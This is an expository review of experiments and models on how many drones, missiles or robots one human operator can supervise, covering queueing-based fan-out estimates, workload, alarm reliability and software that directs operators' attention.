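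Cummings and Mitchell then put the measurements from the busy session into both versions of the fan-out equation. Including wait time lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The drop was 36 per cent even for the super-active group, whose drones did not have to wait for anyone to arm or fire their weapons. Only the revised equation reflected the active group's struggle to manage its four drones.

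Each of the twelve people supervised four drones, so the percentages compare the predictions of two equations. The experiment did not test whether a person could manage the number of drones that either equation predicted, so it does not show how accurate the predictions were. The 36 per cent figure also comes from only three people. The finding that most waiting went unnoticed has better support because it draws on all twelve.

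The researchers had also predicted how more automation would change each kind of delay, which the experiment did test. Deciding took less time with more automation, roughly as they expected, and so did queueing, except in the active group. They were wrong about the time lost to not noticing problems. They had expected the super-active group, which used the veto design, to become inattentive and overlook problems for about as long as the manual group, but it lost the least time this way of any group.

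Mitchell and colleagues concluded that there will always be an upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise, because more autonomy cannot entirely stop operators from failing to notice a vehicle that needs help. The experiment supports a weaker claim. More autonomy could still raise the limit a long way, because agents that need help less often give the operator fewer chances to miss something. The participants were also far from expert, and Mitchell and colleagues thought more training would reduce the unnoticed waiting, though they expected it to remain the largest part of the total waiting time.

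### Better scores and wrong targets

The super-active group had the highest performance scores and the shortest total waiting time. In the busy session, however, its score was significantly better than the active group's but not the manual or passive group's.

The experiment also measured whether operators stopped bad actions. Now and then the simulated headquarters cancelled a target by sending a red message with an audible alert. The veto software would still attack the target unless the operator stepped in. Across all four groups, the drones destroyed one cancelled target in the quieter sessions and seven in the busy ones, out of about 60 planned opportunities to do so.

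The super-active group destroyed more of these targets than the passive and active groups. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell suggest that the reason was automation bias, with people letting the software fire without checking its targets against the latest orders. They conclude that a veto design might suit reconnaissance but may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, even if it improves overall performance.

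The experiment is weak evidence for automation bias, though. Mitchell and colleagues report that the manual group, whose members had to fire every weapon themselves, destroyed the most cancelled targets. They attribute this to a heavy workload and a habit of scanning the screens in a fixed pattern. The groups made only eight errors in total, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. With three people in each group, one person's poor performance could have changed the order.

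The super-active group also stopped many attacks. Mitchell and colleagues counted 13 correct cancellations, and the operator used the veto box in only five of them. In the other eight, the operator removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps but did not depend on reacting to the countdown.

It is less clear how well this group understood the situation. Mitchell and colleagues relied on observers' ratings because participants' answers to questions during the sessions did not agree with those ratings. By the ratings, the super-active group understood the current situation best but was no better than the others at predicting what would come next. *Operator Scheduling Strategies* gives the same statistics but attributes them to the questions. The ratings also included how long drones circled unnoticed over targets, so they aren't independent evidence that better awareness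 shortened the waiting.

The veto design did not clearly free up attention either. On average, the super-active group took about as long as the manual group to answer the commander's questions. Mitchell and colleagues thought people in the super-active group had to work harder to keep track of actions they no longer took themselves.

### How people coped with too much work

The active group did worst in the busy session, although its software was meant to prevent overload. When the software highlighted a future bottleneck, participants tried to remove it by asking headquarters to postpone an attack. Under the simulation's formula, a request had about an 86 per cent chance of approval at 15 minutes' notice and about a 12 per cent chance at one minute's notice. Participants did not know the formula, and many kept asking until the last moment.

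A successful request could also create a new conflict later in the schedule. While people tried to perfect the schedule, they neglected drones that needed help immediately, and long queues formed towards the end of the session. Some watched the timeline so closely that they sent drones through danger zones visible on the map. Their performance may reflect this design, in which the software could highlight any number of bottlenecks but didn't show how uncertain the distant ones were. When the workload was lighter, the same group performed about as well as the others.

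Cummings and Mitchell describe how two overloaded operators responded. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent a drone through a danger zone. That operator eventually sent two drones home, but the mission was already in serious trouble. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that temporarily concentrating on fewer drones worked better. These are only two examples, and the strategy is safe only if the neglected drones can do no harm in the meantime.

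### Making lapses depend on workload

The revised fan-out equation uses one average wait time for a whole session, so it can't represent an operator who notices everything in a quiet spell and misses several requests ten minutes later. A discrete-event simulation can represent this change because it moves from one event to the next, tracking what the operator and every vehicle are doing.

Nehme built such a simulation, based on a queue, for mixed teams of vehicles. The vehicles generate requests, the simulated operator chooses among them using some strategy, and each request occupies the operator for a certain time. A designer can change the team or the strategy and run the simulation again without recruiting more people. Nehme compared the model with data from online experiments and used it to look for improvements. The model predicted that some of these would cut average waits by 30 per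 cent. Tests of some recommended changes with people confirmed the predicted benefit.

Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, made lapses of attention in this kind of simulation depend on how busy the operator is. In their experiment with 74 people who supervised a mixed team of vehicles, higher utilisation went with longer delays before people turned their attention to a vehicle that needed it. They built this relation into the simulation, which uses the operator's current utilisation to determine how much extra time a vehicle waits.

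Requests that arrive in a burst wait longer, both because they queue and because the operator takes longer to notice them. Suppose an operator who isn't busy notices a stranded drone after ten seconds, and a very busy one after a minute. A model with a constant delay of 35 seconds might give the right average for the shift, but it would make the busiest period look safer than it is. These figures are invented, and the actual relation between workload and noticing time has to come from data on people doing the task.

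Including the link between workload and lapses helped the simulation reproduce the experimental data and predict results for teams with a different structure. The second improvement is more useful, because a model can fit the data used to build it and still fail on a new team. The link is also based on 74 participants, which makes it better supported than the comparisons between groups of three in the four-drone experiment.

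The experiment found an association, so high utilisation may not be the only cause of the longer delays. A difficult situation could keep people busy and also make problems harder to spot. The delays themselves are unlikely to have caused the high utilisation. Missed requests alone would tend to lower utilisation, because an operator who overlooks requests has less to do, as the example with nine drones showed.

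### Predicting overload from moment to moment

A designer can use a simulation to choose a team before a mission, but during the mission it would help more to know when an operator is about to miss something. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapts the fan-out models of Crandall and of Cummings and Mitchell to predict this. Its model combines the current time pressure with eye-tracking data on where the operator is looking.

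In the task, drones were damaged when they crossed hazard areas. Two drones might be approaching a hazard while the operator looks at a third. Average fan-out is the same for this moment as for an easy one with the same three drones, but a model that tracks both the drones and the operator's eyes can distinguish them. Breslow and colleagues treated damage as the sign of overload and predicted when the operator would fail to prevent it. They report that the model also worked well on variants of the task.

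They then connected the model to the control system, so that it alerted the operator whenever it predicted a failure. The alerts halved the rate of damage compared with a control condition without alerts. When a hazard is known in advance, a warning can therefore prevent much of the harm caused by operators not noticing a problem. The comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from the prediction, because the control condition had no alerts. A simple alarm for every drone near a hazard might also have helped, although it would have gone off even when the operator was already dealing with the problem.

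The method also needs a hazard that the computer can recognise. The system had the locations of the hazard areas and could check whether a drone was heading for one. The model would not issue an alert just because a drone's camera was pointing the wrong way.

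## How many vehicles people managed in experiments

The direct way to find one person's limit is to add vehicles until performance falls. Most researchers have tried only two or three fleet sizes, so they can locate the limit only roughly. If people cope with 12 missiles and struggle with 16, the limit could be anywhere from 12 to 15. The limit also depends on what counts as coping, because people can keep up with their main task while missing more of their other tasks.

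### Adding a second drone

In the early 2000s, the US Army had one person fly a Shadow drone and another work its camera. It wanted one person to do both jobs, and eventually to do them for several drones. Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) tested whether one pilot could do both jobs with one drone or two. *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) had already described an experiment with this design in detail.

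Thirty-six student pilots each flew one mission with a single drone and another with two. Each drone had its own screen and joystick. A mission had ten legs of five to eight minutes. At the end of each leg, the pilot circled a large, obvious target, zoomed in and answered a question about it, such as how many tanks stood beside the building. Along the way, the pilot also had to spot a camouflaged bunker and watch four gauges for system failures.

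The researchers divided the pilots into three groups of twelve. One group steered by hand and read everything from the screens. Another also steered by hand, but heard spoken instructions and an alarm when a system failed. The last group had an autopilot that flew to any coordinates they typed in. The table gives each group's results with one drone and then with two.

| Measure | By hand | By hand, with sound | Autopilot |
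|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about main targets answered correctly | 86% → 92% | 86% → 78% | 89% → 88% |
| Hidden bunkers spotted | 57% → 40% | 45% → 28% | 92% → 79% |
| System failures noticed | 85% → 73% | 92% → 98% | 93% → 83% |
| Time to notice a failure | 7.2 s → 10.9 s | 3.6 s → 3.9 s | 8.3 s → 11.2 s |

Adding a second drone did not significantly affect how accurately pilots answered the questions or how well they stayed on course. Pilots prioritized this main mission, and their search for bunkers got worse. The main mission results alone would have given no reason to stop at two drones.

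With a second drone, pilots found more bunkers but also missed more. Each leg had one bunker, so a pilot could find ten with one drone and twenty with two. Steering by hand, the average pilot found about six with one drone and eight with two, while misses rose from about four to twelve. With the autopilot, finds rose from nine to sixteen and misses from about one to four.

Some pilots who steered by hand missed bunkers because they strayed off course and the bunkers never came into view. But they also missed bunkers that did appear on screen, spotting 76 per cent with one drone and only 52 per cent with two. The autopilot helped by keeping the drone on its route and freeing the pilot to look at the ground.

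Wickens and colleagues used the results to compare theories of attention. If people can do only one thing at a time, adding a second drone should double every performance loss, and replacing a visual warning with a sound should not help. If seeing and hearing draw on partly separate capacities, pilots should be able to notice an alarm while they are looking at something else. The alarm results supported the second theory, since pilots who heard alarms noticed failures almost as quickly with two drones as with one. Other results fitted the first theory better, and no theory explained all the results.

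In an earlier experiment by Wickens and Dixon, pilots who were inspecting a target often failed to respond to alarms. This time the researchers offered prizes of $10 and $5 to the best pilots in each group of six, and the problem largely disappeared. They concluded that the earlier pilots had chosen to ignore the alarms. Other differences between the two experiments may explain the improvement, but the result suggests that motivation affects how many vehicles a person can manage.

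Dixon and colleagues concluded from these tasks that one person could fully control two drones if the automation was reliable. Performance still fell as workload increased, even with perfectly reliable automation.

### Eight, twelve or sixteen missiles

Operators can send the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile to a new target in flight, unlike older Tomahawks, which could not change course after launch. To test how many of these missiles one person could handle, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel monitor and redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, which flew and navigated by themselves.

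*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes one such test. One of the operator's two screens showed the missiles and targets on a map, with bars for each missile's launch time, time of impact and remaining fuel. The other had a table of which missiles could still go to which targets, and a chat window for messages from the missiles and superiors. When an urgent target came up, the operator had to choose a missile for it, following set rules.

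Superiors also used the chat to ask questions, such as which missile could reach a certain target soonest. How quickly an operator answered indicated how much attention they could spare from the missiles, and how accurately they answered indicated their situation awareness.

With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three objective measures of performance and had significantly lower situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain therefore put the limit at 12. Workload rose with each increase in the number of missiles, even below that limit, so the task probably gets harder gradually rather than suddenly after 12.

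The result for situation awareness is less certain than the one for performance. In her 2004 article, which also draws on 42 Navy participants using this system, Cummings reported no significant difference in awareness between levels of workload. She suspected that the questions were not sensitive enough to detect a change, or that the chat had made some people lose track of the missiles. The two awareness results conflict unless "workload" in the earlier analysis meant something other than the number of missiles.

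The chat also distracted participants from urgent targets. Cummings had told them repeatedly that redirecting missiles came first and that they should answer questions only when they had nothing else to do, but many answered all the questions before dealing with an urgent target. Those who were still typing ten seconds after an urgent target came up had lower performance scores. The correlation was modest, at −0.29, and Cummings had not planned the analysis in advance. Still, the limit of 12 missiles was measured with a busy chat window and may be different without one.

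An experiment published before the 2007 article had failed to confirm the effect of the number of missiles. Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, gave 42 university students 8, 12 or 16 missiles, with or without the table of missiles and targets. The table helped, but the results did not match earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance. Students may respond to the task differently from Navy personnel, and a failure to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. But the limit of 12 rests mainly on the one group of 42 people in the 2007 article.

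### The 70 per cent limit

Cummings and Guerlain also found that performance fell significantly when utilisation, the share of time an operator spends on tasks, rose above 70 per cent. They proposed this figure as a limit that planners could apply to other vehicles. It would allow an operator no more than 42 minutes of tasks in each hour, and a planner who can estimate utilisation can use it to work out how many people a fleet needs.

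For the drones over the flooded valley, the corrected queueing formula gives a utilisation of 64 per cent with seven drones and 71 per cent with eight. The rule would therefore allow seven drones, while the basic fan-out equation allows ten.

Queueing theory explains why a limit on utilisation should be well below 100 per cent, but not why it should be 70 per cent, since the average wait grows with utilisation without any sudden jump. How long a wait is acceptable depends on how much harm a delay does, so the limit should be lower for a missile with four minutes of fuel left than for a parked robot.

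Later experiments support the general idea better than the exact figure. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings found that people with higher utilisation took longer to turn to a vehicle that needed them, which is consistent with either a gradual decline or a threshold. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, operators worked with software that prompted them to consider new plans at three different rates. Frequent prompts could overload them and lower the whole system's performance. Operators also did worse if they disagreed with the software about when to consider a new plan, or disliked drones in general, so being busy was not the only cause of poor performance.

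The rule has a more serious weakness when operators overlook problems, because missed requests lower utilisation. In the earlier example with nine drones, a planner using the 70 per cent limit would have rejected the attentive operator, whose utilisation was 78 per cent, and accepted the inattentive one, at 64 per cent. The rule makes sense as an upper limit when planning a team, but an operator below 70 per cent may still be missing requests.

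### The comparison with air traffic control

Cummings and Guerlain pointed out a similar pattern among air traffic controllers, who are trained professionals in an established job. In studies, controllers performed worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11, which are close to the figures of 16 and 12 for missiles.

The similar limits may also be partly a coincidence, and they do not show that people have a general capacity for about a dozen moving objects. Every airliner has a crew that flies it, watches its systems and can refuse a dangerous instruction, while a missile has only its software and the operator. Controllers also have to keep aircraft apart, so each extra aircraft adds possible conflicts with all the others. Going from 11 to 17 aircraft in the same airspace raises the number of pairs from 55 to 136. A controller can ignore most of these pairs because most aircraft are far apart,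 but the work can still grow faster than the number of aircraft.

### Four, eight or twelve search robots

Robots searching a collapsed building may need directions at every turn, unlike missiles, which navigate by themselves. *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) tested people using 4, 8 or 12 simulated robots to search for victims after a disaster. People did better with 8 robots than with 4 or 12. Workload rose with the number of robots, and each additional robot contributed less.

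To find out which part of the job caused the trouble, Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, gave people one of three tasks:

- The full task was to choose the robots' paths and use their cameras to look for victims.
- The exploration task was to direct the robots so that they covered as much ground as possible, without looking for victims.
- The search task was to look for victims through the cameras while the robots followed paths set in advance. The researchers chose paths that resembled the ones people had laid out in the other two tasks.

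In *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, Lewis, Wang and colleagues (2010) compared people who both explored with robots and searched for victims with people who did only one of these tasks. With 12 robots, people doing both found only half as many victims as those who only searched, but explored about as much ground as those who only explored. The researchers concluded that navigation limited the number of robots a person could manage and was the best part of the job to automate.

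Another possible explanation is that people put steering first, as the student pilots did with their main mission, and searched with the attention they had left. If they had put searching first, exploration might have suffered instead. Either way, automating the steering would free attention for the search. The evidence that people reach their limit between 8 and 12 robots is weaker than the number of papers suggests, because the papers all come from one group and use the same fleet sizes.

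The limit is higher than the four to six robots that Crandall and Cummings found best in their maze, although people in both experiments chose the robots' routes. This is probably because neglecting a robot did more harm in the maze, where people lost every robot still inside when time ran out. A search robot that nobody directs stands still, so its operator searches less ground but keeps the robot.

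### When the robots steer themselves

The same group then tested automated steering in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Lewis and Chien, 2010). Thirty pairs of people searched for 25 minutes with 24 robots per pair. Half of the pairs set the robots' routes themselves. The other half had robots that planned their own routes, and steered a robot only when it got stuck. The figures below are averages per pair.

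| Measure | People set the routes | Robots plan their own routes |
|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 639 | 730 |
| Victims found | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Times a victim went past a camera unmarked | 43.1 | 69.7 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 18.6 s | 31.4 s |

Pairs with self-steering robots found more victims, but they also had 62 per cent more missed sightings on camera, while exploring only 14 per cent more area. The number of victims found per square metre did not differ significantly, so the pairs found more because their robots covered more ground, and the people were no better at spotting victims.

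The same victim could pass several cameras, or the same camera twice, so 70 missed sightings do not mean that 70 victims were never found. Self-steering robots also moved almost constantly, so their cameras had more chances to pass a victim. In the other pairs, about four of the 24 robots never received any directions and about eight received only one set, and a robot standing still and facing a wall could not add to the count of missed sightings.

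Even so, automation had moved the bottleneck from steering to monitoring. People had more moving images to watch and took longer to work out where a robot was before marking a victim. *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (2011), another paper from this group on pairs of people with 24 robots, likewise reports that automated path planning improved performance but may have weakened situation awareness. The system would have suited a rescue service that judged it by victims found, but a service that needed to be sure an area was empty would have had reason to worry.

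Sharing the robots did not remove the problem. Some pairs shared all 24 robots, and others split them into two groups of 12. Pairs who shared found more victims and marked them more accurately, but they also missed more sightings. The pairs chose how to organise themselves, so these differences may reflect the people as much as the method. A related experiment, *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (2009), assigned pairs either to share 24 robots or to control 12 each. Pairs with 12 each searched a slightly larger area but did not find more victims.

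### Mixed fleets

In nearly all of these experiments, the vehicles were identical. Real fleets may combine fast and slow drones, or aircraft and boats, whose requests take different amounts of time. The queueing models imply that this variation makes waits longer even if the average request time stays the same. Suppose half of all requests take 20 seconds and the other half 100 seconds, for an average of one minute. If requests arrive at random, the average wait is 44 per cent longer than if every request took exactly a minute, because one long request can delay several short ones.

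The variation in this example is 67 per cent. Nehme's simulated fleets had longer waits once variation passed 40 per cent, well below that level, so a limit measured with 12 identical missiles could be too high for 12 mixed vehicles that create the same total work. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* also suggests that the variety of an operator's tasks may matter more than the number of vehicles.

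### The 2007 comparison

The same paper compared nine results in a table, each giving the largest number of vehicles that one person had controlled effectively. The table includes Ruff's and Dunlap's studies of combat drones, which tested approval and veto. It also includes a study of air traffic controllers by Hilburn and colleagues, and one by Lewis and colleagues (2006) of small flying munitions that search for their own targets. It uses the six steps of automation, from I (none) to VI (the computer acts without the operator).

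| Experiment | Steering | Navigation | Mission | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, no aids | VI | I | I | 1 |
| Dixon and colleagues, autopilot | VI | IV | I | 2 |
| Dixon and colleagues, automatic alerts | VI | I | IV | 2 |
| Ruff and colleagues | VI | IV–V | IV | 4 |
| Dunlap | VI | IV | IV | 4 |
| Cummings and colleagues, combat drones | VI | IV | III–IV | 5 |
| Lewis and colleagues, munitions | VI | VI | IV–V | 8 |
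| Cummings and Guerlain, missiles | VI | VI | IV | 12 |
| Hilburn and colleagues, air traffic control | VI | V | none | 11 |

People managed more vehicles when more of the work was automated. They managed 4 or 5 when the automation helped with navigation and asked for approval of mission decisions. Cummings and colleagues noted that people managed 8 to 12 only when the computer could navigate or make mission decisions without waiting for approval. Operators who don't have to think about routes have more attention for other tasks.

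The missile operators managed the most vehicles in the table, even though the computer still needed their approval for mission decisions. The table therefore does not show that people must give up this approval to supervise a large fleet. The missile task differed from the combat drone task because the missiles navigated by themselves. This matches the later result with search robots, where steering was also the main burden.

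The missiles' speed also made a high number easier to reach. They flew one way, and the operator had little time or fuel to do more than change a target. A drone that stays over an area for hours gives its operator many more decisions to make, so 12 missiles may be less work than five drones. Lewis and colleagues also assumed that the munitions could find targets and divide the work among themselves, which no munition in service could do at the time.

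Several of the maxima are limited by how many vehicles the researchers tested. Dixon and colleagues tested no more than two drones, and Ruff and colleagues no more than four, so their participants might have managed more. Dunlap, however, tested four, six and eight, and settled on four. The figure of five for combat drones is an estimate from a model that used experimental data. The model added up the cost of fuel, missed targets and delays, and predicted that performance would fall markedly beyond about five drones. The best number in the model was two to four, which is lower than the table's "most".

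The table's grades of automation are approximate, and all nine results come from simulators. A larger problem is that the results don't share a standard for effective control. The table lists pilots with an autopilot as able to control two drones, although in the 2003 figures the second drone cut the share of hidden bunkers they spotted from 92 to 79 per cent. If the job had required them to find 90 per cent of the bunkers, their limit would have been one drone.

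The definition of control alone can make a several-fold difference to how many vehicles one person can manage. Porat and colleagues (2016) found in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* that an experienced drone operator could supervise up to 15 drones with a moderate amount of automation, but could manage the missions and cameras of only three.

The rows differ in vehicles, tasks, participants and pace as well as automation, so the table can't show how many vehicles an extra step of automation would add. The rows for Dixon and colleagues are the best guide because only the aids changed between them, but they cover only one or two drones.

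### Which experiments counted misses

For oversight, the important difference between these experiments is what the researchers counted when an operator failed to act.

| What the researchers measured | Experiments | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| Output, the operator's own decisions, workload or awareness | Cummings and Guerlain's missiles; the robot searches that separated steering from looking | 4 to 16 |
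| Also targets, victims or faults that the operator overlooked | Wickens and colleagues' student pilots; Wang, Lewis and Chien's pairs with 24 robots | 1 to 12 |
| Also wrong attacks that the operator approved or failed to stop | Dunlap's combat drones; Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone experiment | 4 to 8 |

To spot a victim, an operator only has to look at what a properly working robot shows, but to catch a drone that proposes the wrong target, the operator has to doubt a machine that is usually right. Dunlap's experiment and the one with four drones come closest to testing whether people catch such mistakes. In both, operators let drones attack things they should not have attacked, and neither experiment gave anyone more than eight drones. The experiment behind the figure of 12 missiles measured how well people redirected missiles, not whether they would have stopped one that had chosen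 the wrong target by itself.

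## Tools that choose where the operator looks

An operator with twelve drones, unlike an operator with one, has to compare the drones after every interaction to decide which to look at next. A wrong choice leaves a drone in trouble waiting.

Designers have tried to automate part of the operator's search for agents that need help. An alarm flags an agent with a problem, and a queue ranks all the agents by need. Software can also learn from experience which agent the operator should help, or the agents can send requests themselves. All of these tools reduce searching, but they also make the operator depend on them being right.

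### How often people choose the right robot

In their 2007 maze experiment, Crandall and Cummings measured operators' allocation of attention separately from the quality of the robots or the interface. With this measure, they found that people chose the right robot less often as the robot team grew.

Nobody knows for certain which robot is the right one to help, so the researchers used data from the experiment to simulate how the robots behaved with and without help, and looked for the selection strategy that gave the best results. They then calculated how often people's choices matched that strategy. The measure depends on the accuracy of the simulation, and a choice it counts as wrong may have been sensible.

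*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008) describes a similar experiment in which on-screen alerts showed when a robot needed a new task or help picking up an object, but did not rank the robots, so people set their own priorities. With eight robots, they sent an average of more than six into the maze in the first minute, although most people could not manage more than six. Towards the end they again had too many robots inside, and spent the last minute calling them back, often too late. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the alerts were not enough.

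### When alarms are wrong

The maze software had access to the exact state of every simulated robot. A real alarm relies on imperfect sensors, and its designer must choose how sensitive to make it. Raising the sensitivity catches more faults but also produces more false alarms.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) compared the effects of false alarms and missed failures. Thirty-nine student pilots each flew one simulated drone, inspected targets, searched for camouflaged objects and watched gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that the researchers rated as 60 per cent reliable. One alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. Pilots knew whether their alarm was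 perfect and, if not, which kind of error it tended to make.

| Alarm | Failures noticed when busy | Time to respond when busy | Share of looking time spent on gauges | Camouflaged objects spotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | 13% | 89% |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 s | 6% | 82% |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 11% | 75% |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 s | 19% | 61% |

The last two columns come from quieter periods, when pilots in all four groups noticed every failure. When the pilots were busy inspecting something, both unreliable alarms were worse than no alarm.

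The eye-tracking data help to explain why. Pilots whose alarm often sounded falsely took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, then spent about seven more seconds checking whether the failure was real. Pilots with a perfect alarm took 4.5 seconds to look. Pilots whose alarm often missed failures looked promptly when it sounded, but they also kept checking the gauges in case it had missed one. That left less time for the camouflaged objects, although the differences in how many they spotted were only marginally significant.

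Each group had only about ten pilots, and each pilot saw only a few failures while busy, so the percentages are rough, but the effect of reliability on noticing failures was statistically significant. Wickens and colleagues cite earlier work that put the threshold below which such automation is no longer useful at about 70 per cent reliability. That figure is a guide for similar tasks and could be different for an alarm that covers a hundred agents.

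False alarms become more frequent as the fleet grows, even if each alarm is as reliable as before. Suppose each drone over the flooded valley gives one false alarm every ten minutes, and the operator takes 30 seconds to dismiss it. Each drone then needs 90 seconds of attention every ten minutes instead of 60, which lowers the basic limit from ten drones to six. An alarm that fails to sound takes up none of the operator's time, but an operator who looks only at drones with alarms may not discover the fault until the drone's next routine request.

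### Advice and orders

A ranked queue goes further than an alarm by also showing the operator which problem to deal with first. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (2011), Crandall, Cummings and colleagues calculated a ranking for the maze task and tested it on people.

Their simulation used measurements of how a robot's state changes with and without the operator's help, and of how long the operator takes to choose a robot. The researchers kept these fixed and varied the order in which the operator helped robots in different states. Robots making good progress always came last, which left 24 possible orders for the other four states. With a separate order for each of the eight minutes, there were 24⁸ possible plans, or about 110 billion. The researchers searched for a good plan with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and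 recombines the best plans found so far.

The resulting plan gave low priority to sending robots into the maze in the last three minutes, when people had tended to send too many. The simulation predicted that people with eight robots would collect more than one additional object per session and lose fewer than half as many robots.

Twelve new participants then supervised eight robots in three ways. In manual mode, they chose the robots themselves. In guided mode, the software highlighted the robots it recommended, but participants could choose any robot. In automatic mode, they clicked "Next" and the software chose a robot, though they could reject its choice.

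Choosing at random would have matched the plan about 30 per cent of the time. People matched it about 50 per cent of the time in manual mode, 60 per cent in guided mode and over 95 per cent in automatic mode. The highlighting therefore changed some choices, but people mostly followed their own judgement. Nine of the twelve did not consider the recommendations ideal or important, although several said the highlighting had shown them a robot they might otherwise have missed.

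Following the plan did not improve the results. Average scores were lowest in automatic mode, but the differences between the three modes were not statistically significant. One reason was that people took about 1.6 seconds longer per interaction in automatic mode than in manual mode. When the software chose the robot, they sometimes had to work out the robot's situation before they could help. The simulation had assumed that interaction time would stay the same.

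The predictions were also fragile. A computer upgrade accidentally made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time for a visual search task from 20 seconds to 15 and was enough to make the original predictions wrong. Even after the researchers corrected for this change, the simulation overestimated the number of objects collected until they also entered the longer interaction times.

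Crandall and colleagues concluded that software should guide operators' attention rather than dictate it. Eight of the twelve participants liked guided mode best, and eight liked automatic mode least, even though it lowered their workload. The experiment supports the warning about relying on a fragile model, but it doesn't show that advice improves performance, since scores in guided mode weren't significantly better than in manual mode either.

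### Learning whom to help

Calculating a ranking requires a detailed model of the task. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) tried to do without one by learning from the operator's own choices. A person can watch four robots and decide reasonably well which to steer. The software learned from those decisions and then made the same kind of choice among twelve robots, which are too many for the person to compare.

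The software gives each robot a score for how useful it would be to take control of it. It assumes that people usually choose robots with high scores, but not always:

chance of choosing a robot = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all robots

If four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the formula gives the first a 61 per cent chance of being chosen, the second 22 per cent and the others 8 per cent each. During training, the software adjusts its scoring until the formula fits the choices the person made. With the larger fleet, it switches the person to the robot with the highest score.

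The formula compares robots, which matters because a robot may need help and still not be chosen if another is in worse trouble. A simpler method, which learns to separate the robots a person chose from the rest, counts that robot as not needing help. Swamy and colleagues tested both methods with a program in place of the human operator, so that they knew its real preferences. Their method picked the robot that matched those preferences 79 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the simpler one.

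They then asked twelve people to steer twelve robots through a video-game maze with hazards. The teams performed significantly better when the software chose the robot. People also found the task easier and felt more successful, but the difference in how successful they felt was no longer statistically significant after they saw their scores. A demonstration with real robots used only three, and one of the researchers operated them.

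In early trials, Swamy and colleagues also tried highlighting the recommended robot instead of switching to it. People tended to find this confusing and preferred the automatic switch, whereas most of Crandall and colleagues' participants preferred the highlighting. The tasks may explain the difference. Swamy's participants steered a robot in a video game from moment to moment and had little time to consider advice, while Crandall's participants, in the earlier maze task, gave a robot a destination and moved on.

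A tool that imitates the operator also imitates the operator's blind spots. If an operator supervising four robots never notices that a camera is pointing the wrong way, the software has no examples from which to learn that this matters. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that when the operator's judgement is poor, their method can at best match it.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extended the problem to many robots and several supervisors. All the robots used the same control software, which learned from every correction. Helping one robot could therefore improve the whole fleet, and the choice of robot affected what the fleet learned.

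Their best method helped robots in this order:

1. Robots that had failed and could not continue without a reset.
2. Robots whose software was uncertain what to do.
3. Robots that were likely to fail soon.

At first, the tool left failed robots waiting so that supervisors could make corrections that would help train the fleet. Each supervisor also had to stay with a robot for a minimum time to avoid constant switching.

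In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, this method achieved up to 8.8 times the alternatives' "return on human effort", roughly the number of completed tasks divided by the time supervisors spent helping. However, the supervisors were programs, and the simulation assumed they understood every situation perfectly and could switch between robots instantly. These assumptions remove most of the difficulties that earlier experiments found in people.

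In a physical test, two people helped four robot arms push cubes to a target, and the new method did only slightly better than the others. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty was a poorer guide with people because a person may choose any of several equally good moves. Software trained on those choices can be uncertain which move to make even though any would work. Confident mistakes are worse for oversight, because if nothing else suggests a failure, the robot goes to the bottom of the list.

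### Robots that ask for help

A robot can also monitor itself and request help. The usual method is a fixed rule, such as sending an alert when the robot has barely moved for several seconds. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used records of 134 simulated missions to train a robot to make this decision. Its software learned to estimate how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add.

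Twenty people each supervised a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions while checking the labels it had given to objects in its pictures.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

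The learned requests led to more exploration with fewer interruptions. Participants said that alerts helped most when they were busy checking labels. The results do not include how many wrong labels people caught, so they do not show whether people used the attention they saved to find errors.

The software sent most requests when the robot was making little progress, and among those cases it sent more when it predicted that help would work. This is a good way to ration attention, but a stuck robot can send few requests because people seldom manage to free it. An operator who assumes that a robot that sends few requests is fine could overlook it. With several robots, two could also request help at once, and the operator would need a way to choose between them, a problem Jiang and colleagues left for future work.

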